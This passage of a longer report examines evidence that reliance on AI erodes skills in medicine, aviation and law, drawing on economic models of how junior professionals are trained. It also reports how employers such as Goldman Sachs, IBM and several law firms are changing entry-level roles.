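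At most, this evidence suggests that some doctors search less carefully without AI during periods when they otherwise use it. None of the three studies shows that experienced doctors permanently lose the ability to find adenomas.

### Airline pilots

Aviation has a longer record, because airlines have let automatic systems do much of the flying for decades. In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly by instruments, stopped them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at cognitive tasks such as recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position. American rules reflect this difference. A pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly without passengers under visual flight rules, but only six months under the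 more demanding instrument flight rules.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who fly regularly. Sixteen airline pilots, averaging about 17,800 flight hours, flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different automatic systems switched off. Only two ever practised with all of the relevant systems off, yet the group's control of the aircraft was mostly sound. The pilots had the most trouble holding the assigned speed when they flew an aborted landing by hand with some automation still on.

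The pilots had more trouble with navigation. None of them kept up the older method of navigating by radio beacons, which requires the crew to track the aircraft's position themselves. All but one could still tune in a beacon, but when the pilots had to navigate this way, they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet. Those five misses averaged almost 4,700 feet. The pilots also had difficulty recognising instrument faults after the researchers secretly disabled the warning system.

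The researchers had not tested these pilots before they began using automation. They inferred a decline because all 16 had once trained thoroughly in the older methods, which is weaker evidence than testing the same people over time.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the autopilot was on, and 7% of the time when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots' performance on the cognitive tasks was linked to how often their minds wandered with the automation on. Casner and colleagues conclude that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they follow closely what the automation is doing. These results fit the idea that the Polish doctors' attention slipped.

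The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded to worries about manual flying by both requiring and encouraging practice. It issued a safety alert on manual flying in 2013 and updated it in 2017, according to Informa Markets' *The Crosscheck*. It also changed its training rules in the FAA's *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, which put more emphasis on manual handling. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Pilots* (2022) lists what airlines must have each pilot practise in a full flight simulator:

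- flying slowly by hand;
- flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings;
- departing and arriving on instruments by hand;
- recovering when the aircraft has gone out of its normal attitude;
- recovering from a bounced landing.

Three of the five mainly test aircraft control, the skill that held up best in the simulator. The loss of reliable airspeed is closer to the weakness found by Casner and colleagues, who used a similar fault in their test. The FAA's later guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), is advisory. Werfelman (2022) reported in *New Guidance for Flight Path Management* that the draft guidance suggested more opportunities for manual flying.

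### Accountants, radiologists, programmers and lawyers

Evidence from other professions is thin. The clearest case of skill loss in office work involves ordinary software. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his colleagues followed accountants who had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

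Budzyń and colleagues cite a radiology experiment in which doctors became worse at finding breast cancer on scans when they expected AI support. That shows people making less effort when they expect help, which isn't the same as losing a skill.

Shen and Tamkin's trial measured how much software engineers learned about a library that was new to them, though Lenharo presents it as evidence of lost skill. Many developers in METR's second trial didn't want to do certain tasks without AI. They may have become worse at those tasks, or they may just have disliked doing slowly what AI could do quickly. In the trial with patent lawyers, by contrast, senior lawyers' unaided work improved after they had used an AI tool and received training in it.

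Surveys add little to this. Lenharo reports that 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses in a 2026 American survey worried about losing skills from relying too much on AI. Worry is weaker evidence than a reported decline, which is weaker than a measured one. People judge their own performance badly, as METR's developers did when they wrongly thought AI had made them faster. Someone who uses AI every day may also have little chance to notice that she has become worse without it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are nevertheless adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills.

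### When lost skill matters

Skill loss matters most obviously when the AI tool stops working. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist, told the Science Media Centre that a cyber-attack could suddenly leave doctors without AI support. If they had come to depend on it, their patients could be worse off than before the hospital introduced AI.

Skill loss also matters when a professional has to check the tool's work, because some errors are much harder to catch than others. If the AI marks a harmless fold of the bowel as a growth, the doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it. If it fails to mark a real growth, she can catch the mistake only by searching the whole bowel herself, a skill she may have stopped using. A law partner reviewing an AI-drafted memo has the same problem when the memo leaves out an argument. If her knowledge of the law fades, she could fall below the skill level needed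 to supervise the tool and lose her advantage over beginners.

Even a professional who notices an error may hesitate to overrule the AI. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI, pointed out that a doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong has to defend that decision, so agreeing can seem safer.

Finally, senior professionals need their skills to teach. In Ide's model, each novice becomes exactly as skilled as the expert she works for, so any loss of skill in one generation of experts would pass to the next. Real trainees also learn from books and other colleagues, which should soften the effect. Researchers have not yet tested whether seniors who rely on AI become worse teachers.

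### The calculator argument

Most people do less mental arithmetic because they have calculators, and few regard this as a serious loss. Van de Sande and colleagues make a similar argument about colonoscopy. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other things, a shift the researchers call "skill reallocation". A doctor who spends less effort scanning each image for growths may spend more on checking that she has seen the whole bowel and deciding what to do about the growths she finds. The researchers consider this shift unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, working badly or misleading.

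Whether some loss is acceptable depends partly on how often the tool is available. Suppose a doctor finds adenomas in 28% of patients before using AI. With AI she finds them in 36%, roughly the improvement that Budzyń and colleagues cite from a pooled analysis of randomised trials, but her rate without it falls to 22%. If she has AI for half of her patients, her average rises to 29%, but if she has it for only a third, it falls to about 27%. She breaks even when she has it for about 43% of them. At the rates measured in Poland, AI would not make up for the loss even if it were always available, because detection with it was still below the original 28.4%.

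Calculators also almost never give a wrong answer to the sum a person has entered, and a rough sense of the size of the result is enough to catch most typing errors. The skill that people lose is therefore not the one they need for checking. Neither is true of current legal AI. The best agent on Vals AI's research test got only 56% of questions fully right, and a lawyer needs much the same skill to check an answer as to write one. A lawyer who relies on AI therefore still needs to know how to read a judgment, but can more safely forget how to format a citation.

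Better AI would make the first condition easier to meet but could make checking harder, because a reviewer who sees one every few months, rather than every day, is less alert and gets little practice at finding errors.

Van de Sande and colleagues also compare AI with autopilot. This comparison supports a more cautious position than the one with calculators, because regulators allowed autopilot but still require pilots to practise without some of their automation. For doctors, van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance with and without AI separately and scheduling regular practice with it switched off, either in simulation or in routine work. Pilots can make mistakes in a simulator without endangering passengers, but a doctor who practises on real patients may miss growths that the AI would have marked, and this risk increases the more useful the AI is. Yuichi Mori, who worked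 on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to skill loss yet.

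## Who pays for training when AI can do the routine work?

A hospital that makes its doctors practise without AI gives up some of the tool's benefit to preserve their skills. A firm that trains beginners gives up more, because a beginner may now produce less than AI does alone. The firm also can't be sure of benefiting from the training it pays for, since the beginner may leave for a competitor.

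### Becker's problem

The economist Gary Becker distinguished specific training, which is useful only at the firm that gives it, from general training, which is useful elsewhere too. Suppose an associate's work is worth $100,000 a year when she arrives and $160,000 after her firm has spent $80,000 teaching her to negotiate contracts. A rival that spent nothing on her training can offer her $160,000. Her firm must match the offer or lose her, and either way it can't recover the $80,000. Becker concluded that firms won't pay for general training, but that workers have good reason to. If this associate had paid for hers, the extra $60,000 a year would have covered the cost in 16 months.

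Few beginners have $80,000, and a bank can't repossess a skill if the borrower stops paying. Juniors have therefore usually paid for their training by doing useful routine tasks for less than those tasks are worth. In Silicon Continent, Garicano writes that a law firm can bill a first-year associate's contract review at $400 to $600 an hour. At 1,700 to 2,000 hours a year, that is $680,000 to $1.2 million before discounts and unpaid bills. Whatever the firm keeps after her salary and its other costs is in effect her tuition fee. Garicano told the research group Epoch AI that AI lowers the value of this routine work, which "devalues the currency with which the apprentice is paying".

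Firms have some reasons to pay for general training themselves. *Relational Knowledge Transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2013) lists the explanations economists have offered. A trained worker may have few other employers to choose from, rivals may not know how well trained she is, and changing jobs takes time and effort. Each of these lets a firm pay her less than she is worth after training, so firms could still have some incentive to train even if AI took over all the routine work.

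### Why apprenticeships are slow

Garicano and Luis Rayo, a professor at the Kellogg School of Management, model one expert and one novice. The expert could teach everything he knows at once, but the novice would then leave without paying. She has no money, can leave at any time with what she has learned, and can't make a binding promise to pay later. So, as Rayo told Kellogg Insight, the expert shares secrets "little by little", just fast enough to keep her from leaving. He keeps all that she produces until she has learned everything.

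Suppose a fully trained graduate produces $272,000 a year and the interest rate is 10%, compounded continuously. For a novice with five years of training left, earning $272,000 a year after she graduates is worth the same as earning $165,000 a year starting now. If she could already produce more than $165,000 a year on her own, she would leave. If she could produce only less, the expert could teach her a little more and collect the extra output. He therefore teaches her just enough to produce $165,000 a year at that point. The same reasoning applies throughout her training, so her output grows by 10% a year until she graduates.

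The expert still has to choose how long the training lasts.

| Length of training | Novice's yearly output at the start | Total value to the expert in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $165,000 | $825,000 |
| 10 years | $100,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 15 years | $60,700 | $910,000 |

The novice's output grows as fast as interest reduces the value of later payments, so every year of training is worth the same to the expert in today's money. His total is her starting output multiplied by the number of years. Adding a year brings him one more payment but makes every payment about 10% smaller, because she has to start from a lower level. Going from five years to six gives him 20% more payments, which outweighs that loss. At ten years, another year adds only 10% more payments, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

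In general, the expert's best choice of training period is one divided by the interest rate, which gives ten years at 10% and 20 years at 5%. The novice's output multiplies by e (about 2.72) over that period, so she always starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of a graduate's output.

Stretching out the training benefits the expert but wastes a good deal of output, since the novice could have been fully productive from the start. The more patient both of them are, the longer the expert makes the training last and the more output is lost. Long hours of dull work in a junior's early years are therefore a poor guide to how much time she needs to learn the job.

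### The rule of e

*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) adds AI that can do the simpler work alone, so a novice is useful only if she can produce more than the AI. The paper defines the "expertise leverage ratio" as a graduate's output divided by that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. Garicano's slides, *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), instead divide the value of an expert with AI by the value of AI alone. The two ratios are nearly equal because a novice who barely outperforms AI produces about as much as AI does.

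Suppose a graduate produces work worth $272,000 a year and AI alone produces $50,000. The ratio between them is 5.4, well above e, so AI changes nothing and the expert still starts the novice at an output of $100,000. If AI improves until it produces $136,000 alone, the ratio falls to 2 and the expert has to start the novice at $136,000. Her output still grows by 10% a year, so it doubles to the graduate's level in ln 2 / 0.1 years, or about 6.9. When the ratio is below e, the length of training is the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the interest rate. At a ratio of exactly e, the formula gives ten years, which matches the original model.

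A footnote in the 2013 paper already covers this case, in which novices can produce something before any training. If they can produce more than 1/e (about 37%) of a graduate's output, training begins at that level and output grows at the interest rate. The 2025 paper's main result agrees with the calculation. Training has a fixed length when the ratio of a graduate's output to an untrained novice's is above e (about 2.7), and it shortens when the ratio is below e. Above e, training is also at least as profitable as it was before AI, and more profitable if AI makes graduates more productive. If a graduate's output rose from $272,000 to $400,000, the expert's total would rise in proportion, to about $1.47 million.

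The same formulas show how much the expert loses below e, with a graduate's output held at $272,000.

| Ratio | Yearly output of AI alone | Length of training | Total value to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| e or more | up to $100,000 | 10 years | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | $136,000 | 6.9 years | $943,000 |
| 1.5 | $181,000 | 4.1 years | $735,000 |
| 1.2 | $227,000 | 1.8 years | $413,000 |

When the ratio falls below e, the expert loses value slowly at first, with less than 6% gone at a ratio of 2. Training stops only when the remaining value no longer covers the cost of hiring and onboarding a novice. If that cost were $500,000, the expert would stop hiring at a ratio of about 1.26. Garicano likewise warns in his slides that the risk of collapse is greatest where onboarding costs are high.

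A novice who does get hired is better off with a lower ratio, because the expert has to give her more knowledge for free at the start and she graduates sooner. Rayo describes the effect on partners in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026). Associates who start on more advanced work finish their training much sooner, so the firm earns less from each of them over time.

The model depends on two assumptions that may not hold in a law firm. One is that the expert can teach as fast as he likes. If judgement takes years to develop, a firm can't start a graduate at $136,000 by teaching her more on the first day. It would have to support her until she reached that level, or hire someone who already had. Rayo hopes universities will bring students to that level, mainly by teaching general principles that apply to many kinds of work.

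The other assumption is that the firm gains everything the novice produces. That is reasonable if it has enough clients to use both her and AI. But if it has a limited number of cases and could give hers to AI, it gains only what she adds beyond what AI would produce. Repeating the calculation on that basis shortens training at every ratio, to eight years at a ratio of 5 and five years at a ratio of 2. A ratio above e would then no longer guarantee that AI leaves training unharmed.

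### Which experts do the teaching

Garicano and Rayo consider one expert and one novice, so their model can't show what happens when juniors move between employers. Ide's model covers a whole economy. Novices end up as skilled as the experts they work for, so they accept lower pay to work for better ones. So many want to work for the best experts that pay would have to fall below zero to balance supply and demand. But novices have no savings and can't borrow against skills they don't yet have, so they can at most work for nothing. Ide thinks this helps to explain why top professional firms turn away so many applicants and can demand such long hours for the pay.

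In the earlier example, every novice kept a job after automation, but each project needed three novices instead of four, so the top third of experts did the teaching instead of the top quarter. If one expert in 16 is at least twice as skilled as the least skilled expert, and skills follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, each generation is 41% more skilled than the last when the top quarter teach and 32% more skilled when the top third teach. Automation raises output by about 24% immediately, because more experts are running projects. The gain is gone by the third generation, and from the fourth onwards output is lower than it would have been without automation.

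The best experts would take on more novices if they could, and the novices would benefit for the rest of their careers. But the novices can't pay for those benefits in advance, so the experts ignore these future gains when they decide how much to automate.

The opposite can happen if AI also reduces the time an expert spends supervising each project. In the example, a top expert who runs one project with three novices could train six if she had time to run two projects. Each generation would then be 57% more skilled than the last, compared with 41% before AI. She would need to run about a third more projects to train as many novices as before. Technologies that create new work for novices also speed up growth, because the best experts hire more novices.

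Ide offers two reasons why the early evidence on generative AI fits displacement better than this kind of expansion. AI may not yet save experts enough time, or human attention may limit how many people one expert can supervise. Better AI should help with the first problem, but if attention is the limit, the best experts may stay as scarce as they are now.

### When every firm relies on the others to train

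In Garicano and Rayo's model and in Ide's, training fails because a junior can't pay the person who would teach her. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, examines a problem that would remain even if she could pay. In its model, people learn by doing tasks, and they learn faster when firms leave more tasks to workers. Once they have learned enough, they choose to become managers, who use their skill and the same technology to create new tasks.

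If 100 similar firms hire from the same pool of managers, a firm that keeps a task for its juniors when a machine would be cheaper bears the whole cost, but most of the managers who learned from that task will end up elsewhere. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the industry and creates too few new tasks. A single worker can't change this by offering to work for less, because her pay is too small a part of the firm's costs to affect its decision to automate. Economists call a decision's effect on outsiders an externality. Afrouzi and colleagues read Garicano and Rayo's model as having no externality, because training in it depends only on what the expert and the novice can gain from each other.

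When on-the-job learning matters enough, the same economy can settle into either of two states. In the first, juniors' pay is low, so firms leave many tasks to them. They learn quickly and become skilled managers, who create more tasks for the next juniors. In the second, juniors cost more and firms automate more, so people learn little and there are fewer skilled managers to create new work. Total output and workers' lifetime welfare are higher in the first state, although juniors earn less there. Firms' profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to try to move from one to the other.

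Cheaper AI widens the gap between these states. Where people learn a lot, it helps managers create more tasks, and learning speeds up. Where they learn little, it replaces still more junior work until learning stops, which Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. They recommend taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidizing spending on new ones at the same rate. A tax on all AI could backfire because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create work.

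*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives a similar warning about general knowledge, which people produce by making an effort to learn and which everyone can share. If AI advice becomes accurate enough, people may stop making that effort, and the shared knowledge eventually disappears even though each person still gets good advice. This harms everyone who relies on the shared knowledge, whereas in Afrouzi and colleagues' model the harm comes through pay and promotion.

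### Would loans to juniors help?

If juniors can no longer cover the cost of their training by doing routine work, they could pay for it themselves. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts a move from "learning while earning" to "paying to practice" in simulated work, which AI could make cheaper and more personal than traditional training. Someone would still have to pay for the simulations and the trainees' living costs. Whether loans to trainees would solve the problem depends on why there is too little training.

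*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) shows that automating junior work can do harm even when everyone can borrow freely and all markets work perfectly. In its model, a person chooses between an ordinary job and a career that requires working as a junior before becoming a senior. Suppose, with made-up figures, that the career pays $40,000 a year in its first half and $60,000 in its second. Under the paper's pay formulas, if AI can do the junior work for 10% less, junior pay falls to $36,000, because no firm will pay a person more than the AI costs. Senior pay rises to about $64,400, because cheaper junior work makes seniors more productive.

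Junior and senior pay now add up to slightly more than before, but more of the money comes later. If a dollar in the second half of a career is worth 50 cents at the start, the career's value has dropped from $70,000 to $68,200. Some people choose the ordinary job instead, leaving the economy with fewer experienced workers and lower output. A large cost saving has the opposite effect. If AI did the junior work for a quarter of its old cost, junior pay would be $10,000, but senior pay would be about $151,000, and the career would be worth $85,600 at the start.

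On this account, later juniors lose from cheaper junior work. Today's seniors gain because they get the higher senior pay without having had the lower junior pay. Any policy that prevented the fall in output would make someone worse off, most obviously today's seniors.

| Model | Why fewer people gain expertise | Would loans to juniors help? |
|---|---|---|
| Garicano and Rayo | juniors have less useful work to pay with | yes, they could pay the expert in cash |
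| Ide | juniors can't offer the best experts more than free work | yes, they could pay for a place |
| Afrouzi and colleagues | firms ignore skills that people will use elsewhere | not by themselves, because firms would still automate too much |
| Asriyan and colleagues | more of the pay comes late in the career | no, because juniors can already borrow |

Loans would also be hard to arrange because lenders can't take back a skill, which is why juniors exchange work for training in the first place. Rayo mentions two alternatives, government grants or loans and having trainees repay the firm by working for lower pay for some years after training. He thinks both are expensive, whether for the apprentice or for society. A firm would also need some way to stop trainees from leaving before they had repaid it. Governments can instead pay employers. According to Silicon Continent, Singapore's SkillsFuture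 scheme refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. Garicano also suggests that competing firms could share the cost of training, which would be a more direct answer than loans to the problem that Afrouzi and colleagues describe.

### Evidence from robots

Asriyan and colleagues also test their theory on an earlier technology, industrial robots. They measured each American occupation's exposure to robots and classed occupations as junior or senior by their workers' experience. They then compared industries using the census and the Current Population Survey. In industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the average age of workers rose, and the pay gap between older and younger workers widened.

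All three results fit the theory, but the first two are weak evidence for it. An industry that stops hiring for any reason will shrink and its workforce will age, as Iscenko and Curto Millet showed for AI-exposed occupations. The widening pay gap is stronger evidence, because the theory predicts that junior pay falls while senior pay rises. But firms in a shrinking industry may protect long-serving employees' pay, which could also widen the gap. None of the results measures whether the younger workers became less skilled.

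When Asriyan and colleagues fitted their model to the American economy of 1980, robots raised total output at realistic cost savings, but so many people left the labour force that growth in GDP almost disappeared. The size of that effect depends on their assumption that people who don't pursue a career with a ladder don't work at all. A graduate who can't become a lawyer will usually find another job, so the result probably doesn't apply to the professions.

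The evidence on AI gives mixed support to these theories. In the ADP payroll records, young people's employment in exposed occupations fell while their base pay changed much less. If juniors could freely pay for training by earning less, as Asriyan and colleagues assume, we would expect pay to have adjusted more. Ide's model fits better in one respect, because its best experts turn novices away instead of cutting their pay. But actual starting salaries are well above zero, so something other than Ide's limit must be stopping them from falling. Firms may fear that a lower salary would put off the best applicants, or they may be hiring only the strongest juniors, whose pay holds the average up.

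The closest thing to evidence of shorter training is earlier promotion at firms more exposed to AI, which José Azar and co-authors inferred from résumés. Garicano and Rayo's model would predict this at a ratio below e. But in the model, people who finish early are fully trained and paid accordingly, whereas Azar and co-authors think early promotions lower mid-level pay. Lower pay suggests that some people are promoted before they have the usual skill.

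### The missing measurements

Nobody has published an expertise leverage ratio for a real profession. According to Kellogg Insight, a company would have to track how much value a highly trained person produces with AI and how much AI produces alone. Even with good records, the ratio would depend on what counts as value. In Vals AI's test of longer legal assignments, the best agent met 96.3% of the individual requirements but completed only 27.1% of tasks in full. If an expert using AI met every requirement, and the client paid for each one, the ratio would be 1.04 and training would barely be worthwhile. If the client paid only for complete work, the ratio would be 3.7, well above e (about 2.7). Most legal work probably falls between these two cases, and the theory gives different answers within that range.

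Economists also lack a good estimate of how much juniors have been paying for their training, which is the gap between what their work is worth and what it costs the firm to employ them. Billing rates overstate this gap because clients refuse some charges and partners spend unbilled hours correcting drafts. Without a better estimate, economists can't easily tell whether firms that cut junior hiring are giving up a profitable arrangement or one that barely broke even. Firms could calculate the figure from their own accounts, and some surely have, but they have little reason to publish it.

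Ide's question of who learns from whom is easier to answer with existing data. Studies of past recessions and of changes in hiring at large firms have found that a young person's first employer affects her earnings and skills for years. Ide cites press reports that some graduates are now joining mid-sized firms that used to struggle to attract them. Résumé data could show whether this is common. Researchers would need to compare where graduates of the same universities went before and after AI, and rank employers by how well their former juniors did later. They would also need to know how many juniors each senior supervises, because graduates could be moving to smaller firms even while the best experts train more people than before.

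The hardest quantity to measure is how much people learn from each kind of task. In Ide's basic model, all routine work beside an expert is equally instructive, and Afrouzi and colleagues assume that people learn in proportion to the number of tasks left to them. But some tasks teach much more than others. An associate who spends a month checking that page numbers match learns little law, so automating that work would barely affect her training. She may learn more in an afternoon of researching a question and defending her answer to a partner. A firm could measure the difference by randomly assigning some juniors to do research while AI does the checking, and others to do the checking while AI does the research, then testing both groups a year later without AI.

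## What are employers and professions doing to train beginners now?

In 2026, without waiting for such experiments, banks, technology companies and law firms announced new kinds of junior job, and several changed how many juniors they hire. Most of the announcements include no figures that an outsider could check. British law firms are the main exception, because many publish how many trainees they plan to take.

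### Managing AI from the first day

On 8 October 2026, Kevin Sneader, who runs Goldman Sachs's business in Asia outside Japan, told a conference in Singapore that young people joining the bank now manage AI agents as soon as they arrive. Earlier generations waited years to manage anyone. According to *高盛高管：年轻银行家入职即管理AI智能体* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界, he said that management was moving from middle managers to front-line staff, and that nobody yet knew where the middle managers would go.

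Taken literally, this is the boldest version of the claim that entry-level work is becoming senior work. Directing agents and managing people both involve dividing up the work, checking it and answering for mistakes. But a manager has usually done her team's job herself, while a new analyst whose agent fills in a financial model may never have built one for a real deal.

In an essay on the Goldman Sachs website, the bank's technology chief writes that good engineers in the new role will also have to be good product managers, who understand the customer, plan what to build, spot risks and biases, and design controls against them. These are senior skills, but he calls this a mindset that the bank must cultivate, so he is describing an aim rather than what new staff can already do.

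Other senior people at the bank worry about the same juniors. Chris Churchman, a partner who leads a working group on AI in the banking and markets business, warned in August that AI could weaken the next generation's ability to think independently (Stenlund, *Goldman Sachs-chef varnar för dummare bankanställda*, 2026). The chief executive, David Solomon, is more concerned about junior bankers failing to learn than about hiring numbers, according to *Goldman Sachs CEO says AI is changing work, not eliminating jobs* (The News International, 2026).

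Goldman's intake has hardly changed. It planned to take 2,400 to 2,500 interns in 2026 and a similar number of permanent recruits. In 2025 it accepted 0.7% of more than 360,000 internship applications, or about 2,500 people (Fortune, 2025). Solomon expects hiring to "contract a little" over the next three years.

Goldman has some 140 applicants for each internship, so it can also choose people who need less training. Its head of human resources, Jacqueline Arthur, says the bank now gives more weight to adaptability, communication and fluency with AI in early-career candidates, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Executive Says Resumes May Be Less Predictive as AI Changes Work*. If its new analysts turn out to be good at directing AI agents, the reason may be selection as much as training, and an employer with ordinary applicants might not get the same result.

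### IBM's rewritten jobs

IBM planned an AI-related hiring pause in 2023, but in February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple entry-level hiring that year, including for software developers. She said AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to rewrite every job (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026).

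Junior developers used to spend 34 hours a week coding. They now work on marketing, visit clients or build new products instead of maintaining old ones. In human resources, junior staff used to answer every question themselves and now step in when a chatbot needs help, Fortune (2026) reports.

LaMoreaux's reason for hiring beginners is partly financial. A company that trains none may later have to poach mid-level staff from competitors at a 30% premium, and those recruits take time to learn how the company works. This argument counters the theory that firms have too little reason to train, but it holds only if the employer expects many of its juniors to stay.

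IBM has promised to triple entry-level hiring but declined to give hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so the size of the increase is hard to tell. IBM cut about 1% of its 270,000 staff in 2025, or roughly 2,700 people. Tripling an intake of 200 would add 400 people and replace a small part of those jobs, while tripling an intake of 2,000 would add 4,000 and more than replace them all. IBM's definition of entry-level also includes people who are changing careers or returning to work, some of whom will have long experience elsewhere.

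The effect on learning is equally unclear. LaMoreaux says the new jobs build more durable skills. Visiting clients probably teaches developers what customers need, which many used to learn late. But they also lose most of the hours they would have spent finding the causes of bugs, and IBM has not said what replaces that practice.

Other evidence from software points to fewer openings. *AI Really Is Eviscerating Entry-Level Jobs, New Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a severe fall in New York City job ads suited to recent computer science graduates. *Legal AI raises US$550m as firms cut graduate intakes* (Neely, 2026) reports that juniors' share of technical hires at Anthropic fell from 27% to 9%. This doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic hired fewer juniors, since the number would have stayed the same if its technical hiring had tripled over the same period. But the lower share does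 suggest that a leading AI company mostly wants experienced people.

### Counting trainee lawyers

Most solicitors in England have trained through a training contract, a two-year post at a law firm that normally takes them through several departments. Legal Cheek, a British website on legal careers, compared the number of places at 109 firms in September 2026 with the year before. The total fell by 1.7%. Twenty-five firms offered more places, 24 offered fewer and 60 made no change.

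Linklaters made the largest cut. Legal Cheek attributes the big reductions mainly to solicitor apprenticeships, in which school leavers work at a firm for six years while studying to qualify. Linklaters takes about six apprentices a year, so it will have roughly 40 once the scheme is full.

That explains only part of the cut. Because training contracts last two years, reducing the intake from 100 to 60 a year takes the number of trainees at the firm from 200 to 120. Forty apprentices would make up half of that difference. They would make up less of the fall in newly qualified solicitors, because each year 40 fewer people would qualify through training contracts and only six to eight more through apprenticeships. The firm says only that it reviews recruitment in line with its future needs. Firms recruit up to two years before trainees start, so the smaller intake may also reflect a guess about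 how much work AI will be doing by then.

A Legal Cheek analysis from before the Linklaters cut found that the combined number of training contracts and apprenticeships was around a record high. American firms account for some of the growth. Ropes & Gray, for example, went from seven London trainees a year in 2019 to 15 in 2026.

The clearest case of a firm citing AI for a smaller intake is MinterEllison in Australia, which cut its graduate intake by 31% for the 2025–26 cycle. Its chief people officer, Rachel Banks, said AI was making routine graduate work more efficient while demand was shifting to complex matters (Robbie, 2026, *AI is coming for BigLaw grads*). In the United States, a 2025 report on the legal market found that firms had slowed associate hiring or shrunk their summer programmes, according to Axios.

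| Employer | Change in junior intake | Reason the employer gave |
|---|---|---|
| Linklaters | 100 to 60 trainees a year | future needs of the firm |
| Clifford Chance | 100 trainees a year, no change | none |
| MinterEllison | 104 to 72 graduates | AI, and demand for complex work |
| Goldman Sachs | about 2,500 to 2,400–2,500 interns | none for 2026 |
| IBM | "tripling", with no figures | AI has changed the jobs |

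MinterEllison's explanation is credible in one respect, because a law firm gains little by telling graduates that it needs fewer of them. But blaming AI also makes an employer sound more modern than blaming weak demand does, and the firm has not published how much each contributed. *How AI is changing the way BigLaw firms are training graduates* (Taylor, 2026) reports that other large Australian firms use similar AI tools, yet their graduate numbers have held up fairly well.

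Taylor asked those firms what graduates now do. They said graduates still research, draft and review documents, but AI handles more of the repetitive work and graduates move sooner to legal analysis, clients and strategy. This closely matches the claim that entry-level work is becoming more skilled, but firms that want to attract graduates have a reason to say so, and nobody has measured the change in hours. Because firms bill by the hour, they could use their records to show how much of a graduate's week has moved from document review to client meetings since 2022.

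### What replaces the lost practice

Employers have so far put more visible effort into teaching juniors to use AI than into replacing the practice that AI removes. Ropes & Gray gives juniors 400 hours to learn AI, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). That is between a fifth and a quarter of an American associate's usual billable year. At the rates Garicano gives for first-year work, the firm would give up $160,000 to $240,000 per junior if she would otherwise have billed all 400 hours. The cost is lower if AI already does some of that work. Even so, this is a far larger commitment than a training course, and the firm is paying for learning time that used to come free with the work.

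Whether the hours make juniors better lawyers depends on how they spend them. An essay from the Harvard Center on the Legal Profession's *The training crisis* argues that good results with AI are the product of four factors, and that knowledge of the field is the scarcest. Suppose, with invented scores and the other two factors set to 1, that training raises a lawyer's skill with AI from 0.5 to 0.9. A senior lawyer whose legal knowledge scores 0.9 goes from 0.45 to 0.81, while a beginner whose knowledge scores 0.2 goes from 0.10 to 0.18. The formula is only a way of thinking about the problem, but if it is roughly right, a junior gains much less from AI training than a senior until she knows more law.

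Most employers have probably done less than Ropes & Gray. *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (The News International, 2026) describes an Open University survey of 1,500 British business leaders. About 45% used AI to get juniors to finish tasks faster, and almost a quarter thought it was creating entirely new jobs. Close to a fifth had stopped entry-level recruitment, and most of those blamed AI. These are the leaders' own accounts, and some may have stopped recruiting for other reasons.

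The same article describes a junior at Catalyst, a London advertising agency, who handles five client accounts that used to need a small team, while AI does the research, first drafts and data. She works with clients years earlier than usual, but she may have nobody near her own level to learn from because the rest of the team has gone. Tobias Green, the agency's founder, worries that employees who no longer do the tedious tasks will learn only how to instruct AI.

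Human resources leaders are more optimistic. In a survey covered by Hale (2026), 94% expected AI to create new entry-level jobs within five years, mostly in managing and supervising AI. They have not yet had to show that people can learn to supervise work they have never done.

Several other ways of replacing lost practice are available:

- **Work without AI.** The large American law firm that keeps its AI tools from junior lawyers until they have the basic skills is the strictest example. It pays for this with slower work.
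- **Longer apprenticeships.** An English solicitor apprentice spends six years at a firm, compared with two for a graduate trainee, so she sees far more real work before she qualifies. The government lets large employers pay for the tuition out of a payroll levy.
- **Rotation.** English trainees already change departments every few months. This gives them variety, but each new department may have automated the same kind of task.
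- **Simulation.** Airlines use it most, because a simulator can reproduce a rare fault on demand. A law firm could do something similar with old files, where partners know how the case ended and which argument the first draft missed.

The closest thing to an evaluation of such training is the trial with patent lawyers, in which juniors' unaided work did not improve. When IBM and Goldman Sachs described their new roles, neither published any test of what juniors learn. Ropes & Gray could run such a test by having half of a year's new hires spend the 400 hours on old cases without AI, then comparing the two groups' memos.

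### What the licensing bodies require

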